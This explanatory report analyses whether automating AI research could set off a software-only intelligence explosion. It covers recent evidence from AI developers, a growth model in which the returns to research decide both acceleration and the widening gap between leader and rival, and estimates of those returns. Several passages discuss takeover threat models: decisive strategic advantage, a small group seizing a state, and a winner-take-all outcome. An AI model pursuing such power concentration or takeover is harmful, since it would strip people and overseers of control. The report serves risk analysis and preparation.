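# Software-only intelligence explosion as a common cause of fast AI takeoff and decisive leads

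## The claim, its premises and the terms it needs

A software-only intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems take over AI research and each round of better software speeds up the next, so that progress keeps accelerating without new computer chips. The idea has become a policy issue because the companies that build the most advanced AI systems now use them for a large part of their own research. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) judge the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, but strong enough to call for urgent preparation. The 22 co-authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of the leading developers OpenAI and Anthropic.

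In such an explosion, AI might improve as much in a few months as it otherwise would in many years, and the developer that got there first might end up so far ahead that no rival could ever catch it. The claim is that these are largely one risk, because the same process would produce both. Suppose one developer is three months ahead of its nearest competitor. At today's pace, that lead means a somewhat better product. If AI researchers made progress twelve times faster, the same three-month lead would equal three years of progress at the old pace.

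In that case the explosion is a common cause of the two outcomes. It raises the probability of each, so they occur together more often than they would if they were independent. A forecaster who gives each outcome a 20 percent chance and treats them as independent will put the chance of both at 4 percent. If nearly every way of reaching either outcome involves the same explosion, the chance of both is closer to 20 percent.

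### The terms

*Software progress* is improvement in what a fixed amount of computing power can achieve. It includes better model designs, better training methods and data, and better programs around a model that let it use tools or work through long tasks. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) cites an OpenAI measurement showing that the computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to the same standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. Some software progress reduces the computing power an existing ability requires, and some creates a new ability. The two overlap, since a developer that learns to train more efficiently can use the computing power it saves to train a larger and more capable model.

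Computing power, or *compute*, has three uses in this argument. Developers need it to train models, in runs that can last three months or more. They need it for experiments that test research ideas before committing to a full training run. They also need it to run AI researchers, which are AI systems that generate text and code as they do research. An improvement can loosen the limit on one use but not on another, so arguments about "compute limits" often go wrong when they don't specify the use.

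The third use explains why automation could change so much. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. In one set of research-engineering tests, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, roughly a human working day. At that rate, OpenAI's capacity would match the work of 20 million researchers, while leading developers employ thousands. The estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. It assumes that a system as good as an expert would need no more computing power to run than present systems do, and it counts the company's whole capacity for running models, including what customers use.

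*Full automation of AI research* is the point at which AI systems can do every task that human AI researchers do. Until then, the research still needs people. After that point, better software directly enlarges or improves the research workforce, which then makes better software.

*Takeoff* is the transition from AI systems with roughly human research ability to systems far beyond it. In a *fast takeoff*, AI progress that would take years at the recent pace happens in a year or less. The definition covers only progress in AI, so hospitals, factories and courts could take much longer to change.

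The *time lead* is how many months a rival will take to reach the leader's current level. The *capability gap* is how much better the leader's systems are than the rival's at the same moment. In the example of the three-month lead, the time lead stays the same while the capability gap grows. *Diffusion* is the spread of a leader's advances to its rivals through publication, product access, copying, staff moves or theft, and can shrink both. A *decisive lead* is a capability gap large and lasting enough for the leader to overpower or permanently outgrow all rivals, though how large the gap must be is disputed.

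### Where the idea comes from

The mathematician I. J. Good set out the central idea in 1965. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could build a better successor, and the successor could do the same. He called the result an intelligence explosion.

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in a long exchange of blog posts whether an intelligence explosion would stay inside one project. Yudkowsky thought a single project's system might improve itself fast enough to leave the rest of the world behind. Hanson expected improvements to come from many contributors and spread among them, as in earlier periods of economic growth. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom linked the speed of takeoff to who wins. He argued that if takeoff lasts days or weeks, the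 first project will probably finish before the second begins, while several projects will probably go through it at the same time if it lasts decades. The winner could gain what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), a level of superiority sufficient for complete world domination.

By 2019 many people in the field thought a sudden jump by one project unrealistic and expected gradual, widely shared growth. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted this picture for the sake of argument and tried to show that one project could still win. He started from the AI researcher Paul Christiano's slogan that the future will resemble the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo argued that in the industrial era a country thirty years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world, and gave the example of the Germany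 of 1939 facing the world of 1910. At Christiano's faster pace, the necessary lead would be between three years and about four months. A project could build such a lead by keeping its own discoveries secret while using everyone else's published ones. Kokotajlo put the chance that some project would gain the ability to take over, even in a gradual takeoff, at 30 percent or more.

A few months later, in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he wrote that he had confused a lead counted in secret ideas with a lead counted in time. Two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart will draw further apart in metres as they accelerate, but they stay three seconds apart. And if nine tenths of the leader's new ideas come from public discoveries, which also help its rivals, the lead in time shrinks dramatically. He concluded that his original argument was wrong, though he still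 thought a decisive advantage possible if a single company did something like 30 percent of the research that mattered. In the software-only case, the leader's own AI systems might make most of the discoveries it uses. Public discoveries would then do less to shrink its lead in time, which could survive while the capability gap widened.

In 2025 several writers linked automated research to lasting advantage. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and four co-authors, describes a race in which a few months' lead matters more and more as AI systems take over the research. Davidson and two colleagues at Forethought examined how a small group with exclusive access to the strongest systems might seize control of a state. In January, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that a temporary lead could become durable because AI systems can eventually help to make smarter AI systems. He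 made this point in support of limits on chip exports to China.

Chan and colleagues write that a country could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace. They add that diffusion might prevent this.

### The five premises

The argument from automated research to a decisive lead needs five premises.

1. AI systems will do most or all AI research.
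2. With the stock of chips fixed, the returns to research effort are high enough for progress to accelerate. In the simplest model this means that each doubling of cumulative research effort brings more than one doubling of software efficiency (a ratio that economists of AI write as *r*, with 1 as the dividing line).
3. The acceleration runs far enough to matter before it meets some limit.
4. Rivals cannot copy the leader's gains as fast as the leader makes them.
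5. A wide capability gap converts into power over rivals.

If the first three hold, there will be a fast takeoff, whoever benefits from it. A decisive lead by this route needs the other two as well. If staff moved freely between laboratories and stolen models turned up abroad within weeks, the whole industry could accelerate together and keep much the same ranking. Conversely, if the second premise fails, a company might still build a commanding position over a decade by buying more chips than anyone else, but the explosion would not be the cause.

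Several frictions count against the second and third premises. Ideas get harder to find, and extra researchers duplicate one another's work. Experiments need compute, and training needs data. Some tasks may be hard to automate, and a training run takes time no matter how many researchers there are. Chan and colleagues list these frictions and think that the feedback between better AI and faster research could overcome them, but they concede that there is little or no direct evidence on some of them.

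### How much AI research AI systems already do

Most of the new evidence from 2026 bears on the first premise. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology warn in *When AI Builds AI* that public knowledge of the subject depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. Anthropic and OpenAI report their own figures, and both sell the systems whose usefulness they are measuring.

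The best-known number comes from Anthropic, which published it in June. *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's AI system, Claude, wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into its main codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it counts lines and ignores their quality. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much as they would have without AI, and the company thinks this was also somewhat high.

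Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated how much a researcher's total output rises when they produce eight times as much code. The increase must be less than eightfold because coding is only part of a researcher's job. Kwa (2026) assumed that the new code was as good as the old and used several standard economic models, in all of which total output more than doubled. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions, and he notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no other human did.

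Code is also the easier half of the premise. Research requires choosing experiments and judging results, and Anthropic reports mixed evidence on these skills. In one trial, Claude-based agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers recovered about 23 percent of the possible improvement in a week, while the agents recovered 97 percent over 800 cumulative hours. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. Anthropic also asked Claude for a better next step at 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unproductive path. Its best model in April beat the human choice 64 percent of the time, with another copy of Claude as the judge. At 127 moments when the human had chosen well, the model's suggestion won only about 20 percent of the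 time. The 20 percent figure matters more, because a system that runs research alone must also match people when they choose well.

In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the index uses a six-step scale from the research group Epoch AI, on which an AI "leads" when it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Claude reached that step on 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. It reached the top step, where a system finds a problem, solves it and deploys the solution without any human, on none of the work that Anthropic measured. The company built the index from internal records, such as Slack messages, that outsiders cannot inspect.

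In the same month, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The same document reports that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary.

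Its follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration*, reported that the agents succeeded unaided on 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, up from 13 percent in March. The success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

Some industry leaders describe this in grander terms. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity", the supposed moment at which machines begin to speed up their own development. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* quotes him but notes that humans still select the research goals and validate the results. By the end of 2026 it was reasonable to believe that AI systems do most of the execution in at least one leading laboratory. It is an extrapolation to say that they will soon do everything, and the difference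 between most and all of the work affects the whole argument. If AI made nine tenths of the work instantaneous and people did the last tenth at their old speed, research would run ten times faster and then stop accelerating. Anthropic has already met a mild form of this limit, with human review of code becoming the new bottleneck.

The best outside check so far is a review METR published in November, based on Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, summarised two further conclusions: AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, and the pace could by default accelerate further. He found it hard to say how much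 of the doubling was due to AI. Anthropic redacted much of the report, partly to avoid showing competitors how to speed up, and McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder for others to check.

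## How one condition governs both the speed of progress and the gap between developers

After full automation, each software improvement enlarges the research workforce but also makes the next improvement harder to find, because researchers use up the easy ideas first. Progress accelerates if the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, and fades if it grows more slowly.

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy example in their Forethought study. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the second doubling takes three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half. If the number of papers needed keeps growing by half with each doubling, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings would take eight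 months in total. If the second doubling instead takes six papers and the third takes eighteen, the first three doublings take two months, three months and four and a half months, and progress slows. If the number of papers exactly doubles each time, every doubling takes two months.

### The growth model

To put this in symbols, let $S$ be the level of software and $E$ the cumulative research effort, meaning all the researcher-months that anyone has spent so far. Both equal 1 at the moment of full automation. The model assumes that

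$$S = E^{r}$$

Doubling $E$ multiplies $S$ by $2^r$, which is $r$ doublings, so the exponent $r$ is the returns to research effort. With $r = 1.5$, doubling cumulative research produces one and a half doublings of software.

Eth and Davidson defend this form by arguing that ideas get harder to find, so steady progress needs ever more effort, and that each idea tends to improve software by a percentage rather than a fixed amount. They also point to transistors and solar panels, whose costs fell by a regular percentage each time cumulative production doubled. That evidence concerns production rather than research, however, and they concede that a mistake here could overturn their analysis.

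After full automation, a developer with a fixed stock of chips for running AI researchers can run twice as many of them when its software becomes twice as efficient. Research effort per month is therefore proportional to $S$:

$$\frac{dE}{dt} = cS$$

The constant $c$ reflects how many AI researchers the chips could run at the start and how productive each one was.

Because $S$ is $E$ to the power *r*, the percentage growth rate of $S$ is *r* times that of $E$. The growth rate of $E$ is $cS/E$, and $E$ equals $S^{1/r}$. Putting these together gives

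$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = rc\,S^{\,1-1/r}$$

Whether growth speeds up or slows down depends on the sign of the exponent $1 - 1/r$. If *r* is above 1, the exponent is positive and percentage growth speeds up as software improves. If *r* equals 1, the exponent is zero, so $S$ drops out and the growth rate is constant. If *r* is below 1, the exponent is negative and percentage growth slows as software improves.

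Each doubling takes $2^{1/r-1}$ times as long as the last. At *r* = 0.7, each takes about 35 percent longer, and at *r* = 3 each takes 63 percent as long. Progress can stay fast for a while even as it slows. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first doubling after full automation took one month, software would improve about thirtyfold within a year at *r* = 0.7. They very roughly compare this to the yearly improvement of leading AI systems today from chips and software combined.

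When *r* is above 1, the shrinking doublings add up to a finite time, and the solution is

$$S(t) = \left(\frac{T}{T-t}\right)^{r/(r-1)}$$

Here $t$ is the time since full automation and $T$ is the time at which $S$ goes to infinity in the model. Nobody in this literature expects software to actually become infinite. Chan and colleagues note that some problems must be solved in sequence and that hardware speed is physically limited. Philosopher Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treats $T$ as physicists treat infinities in their equations, as a marker of where the model must stop working and something new must begin.

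A cautionary example comes from 1960, when von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve of this type to two thousand years of world population (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *The Singularity Has a Distribution*). The curve goes to infinity on 13 November 2026. It had described the earlier acceleration well, but population growth departed from it decades before that date.

### Other versions of the threshold

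Published models write the growth law differently, and *r* does not always mean the same thing. Chan and colleagues use two parameters, $\lambda$ for how much extra progress comes from extra research labour at a given moment and $\beta$ for how fast ideas get harder to find. Their *r* is $\lambda/\beta$, and the simple model above is the case where $\lambda$ equals 1. Both versions have the same dividing line, but the speed on either side of it can differ. Chan and colleagues' central values, 1.40 for $\lambda$ and 1.01 for $\beta$, give an *r* of about 1.39 and make each doubling take 76 percent as long as the last. The simple model with the same *r* gives 82 percent. Ord uses *r* for the power to which software enters the whole growth law, so *r* = 4/3 in his notation is *r* = 1.5 here.

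*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the most general version of the condition. It uses elasticities, which measure the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 percent. If making existing software 1 percent better causes new software improvements to arrive more than 1 percent faster, progress accelerates without any growth in human labour or training compute.

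The feedback can be split into two loops. In one, past discoveries make further discoveries harder or easier. In the other, called the core loop, better software makes AI systems more capable, and more capable systems do more research. In the simple model, at *r* = 1.5, the first loop contributes 1/3 and the core loop 1, for a total of 4/3. At *r* = 0.7, the first loop contributes about −0.43, and the total is only 0.57.

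I. J. Good's original argument described only the core loop in this split. That leaves a gap, because ideas getting harder to find can outweigh even a strong core loop if it happens fast enough. Cunningham and colleagues also stress that the elasticities may change over time, so progress that is accelerating today may not be accelerating next year. Their rough calculation puts current AI research below the threshold but getting closer to it.

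### A second developer

Now add a rival that is identical to the leader but reaches full automation $\tau$ months later. It has the same number of chips, follows the same growth law and learns nothing from the leader. At any moment the rival is where the leader was $\tau$ months ago, so the capability gap is

$$\frac{S(t)}{S(t-\tau)}$$

This ratio is also the factor by which the leader has improved its own software over the last $\tau$ months. The gap therefore widens when the leader's progress speeds up, stays the same when progress is steady, and narrows when progress slows. This follows from the definition of a fixed head start, whatever the exact formula for $S$. Ord warns that automating AI research could widen the capability gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, which would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

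The growth model supplies the numbers. For *r* above 1, the gap is

$$\left(\frac{T-t+\tau}{T-t}\right)^{r/(r-1)}$$

which grows without limit as $t$ approaches $T$. For *r* = 1 it is constant, at $e^{c\tau}$. For *r* below 1 it is

$$\left(\frac{t+B}{t+B-\tau}\right)^{r/(1-r)}, \qquad B=\frac{1}{(1-r)c}$$

and it shrinks towards 1 as time passes, because $\tau$ matters less and less beside $t$. The value *r* = 1 thus separates accelerating progress from fading progress and also a widening gap from a closing one.

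The example below is calculated from these formulas and is not a published forecast. It assumes that *r* = 1.5, that a rival is three months behind, and that at the moment of full automation the leader's software is improving fast enough to double every three months. $T$ is then about 13 months away. The table gives the capability gap at four moments for this case and for two others with the same starting pace.

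| Months since the leader's full automation | Months left until T (for *r* = 1.5) | Gap at *r* = 0.7 | Gap at *r* = 1 | Gap at *r* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 3 | 10 | 1.8 | 2 | 2.2 |
| about 7 | 6 | 1.6 | 2 | 3.4 |
| about 10 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 8 |
| about 12 | 1 | 1.4 | 2 | 64 |

The rival is also improving in the last column. One month before $T$, its software is about 34 times better than at full automation, while the leader's is about 2,200 times better. Under the two-parameter law, with the values that Chan and colleagues use, the same three-month lead gives a gap of about 6 at three months before divergence and 35 at one month before.

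Li and colleagues point out that "doubling every three months" is ambiguous. It can describe the pace at the starting moment, as it does here, or the time the first doubling takes. When progress accelerates, the first doubling takes less time than the starting pace implies, because the pace rises before the doubling is complete. If the first doubling takes three months, $T$ is 14.5 months away. For Chan and colleagues' values and a doubling time of 4.5 months, Li and colleagues get 16.65 months if that time describes the starting pace and 19 if it is how long the first doubling takes.

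The gaps in the three columns are nearly the same when the rival reaches full automation, so an observer could learn almost nothing from the gap at that point about which case applies. Li and colleagues calculate how many improvements an observer would have to see to distinguish acceleration from steady growth. If each improvement makes software 10 percent better, their formula gives about 29 improvements for Chan and colleagues' values and a 5 percent error rate. By then software would be sixteen times better, and on average about eleven of the seventeen months before divergence would have passed. Real observers would do worse, because the calculation assumes that they see every improvement and know the starting pace.

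### The time lead and the capability gap

Like Kokotajlo's two cars, the developers in the example stay three months apart, even just before $T$. Only the amount of progress made in three months changes. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, similarly compares economies that adopt advanced AI at different dates to cyclists who reach a downhill stretch one after the other.

Whether the gap appears to grow depends on the measure used. A rival's lag in months would stay the same while the gap went from 2 to 64. The number of doublings between them would grow less dramatically, from about one to six.

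The practical meaning of a 64-fold software gap is less clear. In the simplest reading, all software progress reduces the compute needed to run AI systems, so the leader can run 64 times as many AI researchers as the rival on the same chips. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" because no individual system in the model becomes more intelligent. Chan and colleagues consider a second reading, in which progress makes training more efficient and so yields more capable systems. They assume that the effective number of researchers grows in proportion to these gains, but admit that this is questionable. The assumption understates the gap if one brilliant researcher can do what no number of mediocre ones can. On the other hand, Cunningham and colleagues note that software efficiency could keep accelerating while capabilities did not, for example if capabilities reached a hard limit.

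Economists and forecasters have applied the same reasoning to whole countries. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* compares steady growth with accelerating growth. If the United States produces eight times as much as the United Kingdom and both grow at the same exponential rate, the ratio stays at eight. If growth keeps accelerating for long enough, a leading country could eventually produce more than 99 percent of the world's output, but only if it tried hard to. RAND models competing blocs in which AI capabilities, deployment and reinvestment reinforce one another until followers can no longer catch up.

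*Decisive Economic Advantage*, an essay that simulates a leader and a follower, reports much longer times than the example's 13 months. Where an intelligence explosion produced the advantage, the median time was about ten years, and the fastest cases took about three. Only 82 of 4,000 simulated histories reached permanent dominance by accumulation alone, without an explosion, and those did so mostly because the leader had more hardware. The essay tracks incomes, which presumably respond to better AI more slowly than software does. It models nations with factories and trade, so its results support the logic of a widening gap more than any particular number for AI companies.

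### What a difference in compute does

In the simple model, compute for running AI researchers sets how fast a developer moves along the growth curve. A developer with half the compute has half the research effort at every level of software, so it follows the same path at half the speed. $T$ is therefore inversely proportional to compute. In the worked example, the leader reaches the point of divergence after 13 months, and a developer with half its compute would take 26.

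A shortfall in compute therefore works like a delay that grows over time. A rival that reached full automation on the same day as the leader, but with about a fifth less compute for running AI researchers, would gradually fall three months behind.

More compute can make up for a late start. A rival that starts three months late with one and a half times the leader's compute will match the leader's total research nine months after the leader started, and then pull ahead. But it has to catch up before the leader's progress speeds up sharply. In the example, it needs over 30 percent more compute than the leader to catch up before $T$. With exactly 30 percent more, it stays behind by a constant factor of 2.2.

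Ord explicitly includes compute in the growth law and gets a more general result, in which $T$ depends on compute raised to the power $\lambda$. If researchers duplicate one another's work so much that $\lambda$ is 0.5, halving compute increases $T$ by about 40 percent instead of 100 percent.

Forethought makes a parallel argument about countries. It argues that if every country gained the new technology at the same time, a country with a quarter of world output could not outgrow the rest, because the others could trade as a bloc with the remaining three quarters. When growth accelerates, the larger party pulls ahead, as long as it doesn't start late.

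Unequal compute is also an exception to the rule that one threshold governs both outcomes. At *r* = 1, a rival with half the compute progresses at half the rate, so the gap keeps widening even though nobody's progress is accelerating. With the example's starting pace, the gap would reach 4 after a year and 16 after two. At *r* = 0.7, the gap would level off at about 5, whereas a gap caused by a late start would close. The threshold therefore determines whether a head start grows or shrinks, but a compute advantage can last on either side of it.

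### Delays and luck

In the model, each improvement takes effect immediately, but real developers must first train, test and deploy a new system, which can take months. Ord calls the time one cycle of the feedback loop takes the *generation time*, and shows that software cannot diverge at a finite date unless the generation time falls rapidly towards zero. He also describes a kind of growth, neglected in earlier models, that is faster than any exponential but never diverges at a finite date.

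Li and colleagues reach a compatible result. In their version with a fixed deployment delay, $T$ disappears however short the delay is. Progress still accelerates if *r* is above 1, and in the long run each delay period multiplies the number of doublings achieved so far by *r*. With *r* = 1.5 and a delay of three months, a leader that has achieved 9 doublings will have about 13.5 after three months and 20 after six. A rival three months behind will have 6, 9 and 13.5 at the same points. The leader's advantage grows from a factor of 8 to about 23 and then to more than 100. So the objection removes the divergence date but not the widening gap. Ord is more sceptical about how long such a phase would last, and thinks it would probably end once developers can no longer shorten the generation time. If growth then settled into a steady exponential, the gap would stop widening.

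Chance complicates the assumption of two identical developers. Li and colleagues treat improvements as discoveries that arrive at random, more often as software gets better. In their model, the threshold is still *r* = 1. An explosion is certain to happen eventually if *r* is above 1 and impossible otherwise, but its date depends on chance.

How much luck matters depends on the size of a typical discovery. With Chan and colleagues' values, and discoveries that each improve the software by 10 percent, the formulas of Li and colleagues give an average divergence date about 17 months after full automation, with a standard deviation of about 2.3 months. If each discovery is a doubling instead, the average is 19 months and the standard deviation about 7. In either case, two equal developers that started on the same day could easily end up several months apart. A three-month lead could thus arise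 without any difference in talent, secrecy or spending, and a developer three months ahead at full automation could lose the race through bad luck.

As the date of divergence approaches, uncertainty about it shrinks only in proportion to the time remaining. A leader that thought divergence was a month away would have as large a percentage error in its estimate of the remaining time as one that thought it was a year away.

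### What the model takes for granted

The table lists the main assumptions, which premise of the overall argument each belongs to, and what happens to the worked example when the assumption fails.

| Assumption | Premise | The worked example without it |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems do every research task | 1, AI does the research | If people remain the limit, research effort stops growing and the gap shrinks towards 1. |
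| Experiments never run short of compute | 2, returns are high enough | If the shortage pulls *r* down to 0.7, the gap never exceeds 1.8. |
| Software has no ceiling | 3, the acceleration runs far enough | With a ceiling at 1,000 times the starting level, the gap peaks at about 36 and is gone three months later. |
| Nothing spreads from leader to rival | 4, rivals cannot copy fast enough | If copying cuts the time lead to one month, the gap a month before T is 8 instead of 64. |
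| Both developers have equal compute and equal luck | None of the five; nearest to 4 | A rival with 50 percent more compute for running AI researchers overtakes after nine months. |

The last row points to a weakness in the fourth premise, which covers only copying. The premise also needs to cover outspending, since a rival can close the gap that way without learning any of the leader's secrets.

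*Three types of intelligence explosion* argues that an explosion confined to software would by default concentrate power in one country or company, whereas one that also involved chip design and manufacturing would be spread across many countries and industries. The model is consistent with this, since a developer that needs only its own chips and its own AI researchers has no suppliers to share its gains with. But the model does not cover power, which is the subject of the fifth premise. If software has a ceiling, the model does limit how long a leader has to turn its lead into something more lasting. The gap closes once the rival reaches the ceiling too, so a leader three months ahead would have only about three months after its own progress stopped.

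## Estimates of the returns to AI research

No developer has fully automated its research, so nobody can observe *r* under those conditions yet. Researchers estimate it from years when people did the research, and assume that the returns would be the same for AI systems.

### How to measure r

The growth model suggests a method. If software equals cumulative research effort raised to the power *r*, and effort grows at a steady rate, then software grows *r* times as fast as effort:

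$$r = \frac{\text{growth rate of software efficiency}}{\text{growth rate of research effort}}$$

Each rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so doubling in a year counts as 0.69 and tripling as 1.10. If efficiency triples every year while the research workforce grows 2.3-fold, *r* is 1.10 divided by 0.83, or about 1.3. If efficiency only doubles, *r* is about 0.8. A modest error in either rate can therefore move the estimate across 1, the threshold between accelerating and fading progress.

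Efficiency growth is hard to measure. Researchers have to know how much compute went into each model, and outside estimates for models released since 2024 are uncertain. They also need a test that stays informative for years, but AI systems soon reach top scores on most tests. Most studies measure the compute needed to train models, but the size of an automated workforce depends on the compute needed to run them.

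Estimates of *r* depend on whose research effort is counted. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites growth of about 2.3-fold a year in OpenAI's staff since late 2022, but only about 23 percent a year in research and engineering staff across the sector. The faster rate is right if a laboratory's progress comes from its own people, but the slower rate is closer to the truth if progress comes largely from ideas that the whole field publishes. With the efficiency growth that Tadepalli uses, *r* is about 1.1 at OpenAI's rate and more than 4 at the sector's.

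Another problem is that compute grew alongside the research workforce. Chan and colleagues warn that the calculation may credit researchers with gains that required larger training runs. The historical *r* would then be too high for an explosion in which the stock of chips stays fixed.

### From chess programs to language models

The starting point for this literature is a 2024 survey by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of ways to estimate how research turns into ideas. For computer chess, they found an *r* of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Progress in chess is unusually easy to measure because rating lists record how strong the programs were each year. But chess is a narrow field, and its returns may be a poor guide to those for language models.

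Eth and Davidson's Forethought study divided the rate of efficiency gains in several areas of software by the growth of research inputs, and found values of *r* between 1 and 4. They concluded that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Thomas Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025) uses a central value of 1.2 for *r*, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Both studies draw heavily on the 2024 work by Besiroglu and his co-authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

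In 2025, Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated *r* for three subfields of AI, using published research as a stand-in for the amount of labour. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Language models had the highest, 1.89, and the only 90 percent interval wholly above 1, from 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals were 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision and 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error.

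A count of publications can be too narrow, leaving out neighbouring fields that supplied important ideas, or too broad, including work that contributed nothing. The error matters when the number of people left out grew at a different rate from the number counted.

Chan and colleagues also write that the true *r* could be higher, because most estimates leave out both improvements made after a model's first long training run and better programs for letting models use tools. But economists have tested these growth equations mainly against growth of a few percent a year, and nobody knows whether they hold when research labour grows by orders of magnitude.

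### The forecast of a tenfold pace

Chan and colleagues turn the estimates by Ho and Whitfill into a forecast. They average across the three subfields, which gives the values of $\lambda$ (1.40) and $\beta$ (1.01) from the previous section. Because the difference is 0.39, each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by about 1.31. After about eight and a half doublings, the growth rate would be ten times higher, and a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. Chan and colleagues assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how fast software alone doubles training efficiency, and that each later doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. They round up to nine doublings, which take about 17 months.

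This forecast holds only if AI systems can do all AI research, *r* stays at its estimated level, and no shortage of compute or data slows progress. The calculation is cautious in one respect, because it starts at today's pace. Chan and colleagues expect that a single developer could run the equivalent of millions of researchers, which might speed up progress as soon as automation was complete.

The value of 1.40 for $\lambda$ is harder to accept. It implies that doubling the number of researchers at a given moment would more than double the speed of progress, even though researchers duplicate one another's work. Tadepalli's model does not allow values above 1. If $\lambda$ were 1 and *r* stayed the same, the tenfold pace would arrive after about 23 months instead of 17.

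### Capability and efficiency

The estimates so far treat research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli thinks this is implausible. It implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

He instead divides AI research into many tasks, some that AI systems can do and others that only people can do. *Capability* is the share of tasks that AI systems can do. *Efficiency* is their research output on those tasks per unit of compute used to run the systems. Doing an already automated task better therefore counts as a gain in efficiency.

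The elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, so extra work on one task cannot fully make up for a shortage on another. If efficiency improves and capability does not, AI systems finish their share of the work ever faster, but the tasks that need people still take as long as before. If capability improves and efficiency does not, developers spread the same chips over more tasks and gain no additional AI researchers. A software-only explosion therefore needs both to improve quickly. Tadepalli gives each its own returns to research effort:

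$$r_E = \frac{\lambda\,\eta}{\beta}, \qquad r_C = \frac{\lambda\,\mu}{(1-\sigma)\,\beta}$$

Here $r_E$ is the return for efficiency and $r_C$ is the return for capability. As before, $\lambda$ describes the gain from extra research labour and $\beta$ describes how fast ideas get harder to find. When the general level of AI technology rises by 1 percent, efficiency rises by $\eta$ percent and the share of tasks that only people can do falls by $\mu$ percent. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is $\sigma$. Progress keeps accelerating only if both returns are above 1, and the lower one determines the pace in the long run.

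The technology level has no natural unit, so nobody can measure $\eta$ or $\mu$ directly. Tadepalli rewrites the returns as ratios of growth rates that researchers can estimate:

$$r_E = \frac{g_\nu}{g_R}, \qquad r_C = \frac{k\,s\,g_h}{(1-\sigma)\,g_R}$$

The formula for $r_E$ applies the ratio from the start of this section to the compute that AI systems need to run. The formula for $r_C$ uses METR's *time horizon*, the time a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate.

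| Input | Meaning | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| $g_\nu$ | Yearly growth in efficiency on a fixed task | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 |
| $g_R$ | Yearly growth in research labour | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 |
| $g_h$ | Yearly growth in the time horizon | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 |
| $s$ | Share of horizon growth due to software and not to extra training compute | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 |
| $k$ | How quickly the amount of work falls off as tasks get longer | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 |
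| $\sigma$ | Elasticity of substitution between research tasks | 0.61 | 0–0.83 |

Tadepalli assumes that an AI system can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. He uses METR's tasks to estimate how much research work is in tasks longer than any given length. With the central value of $k$, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people.

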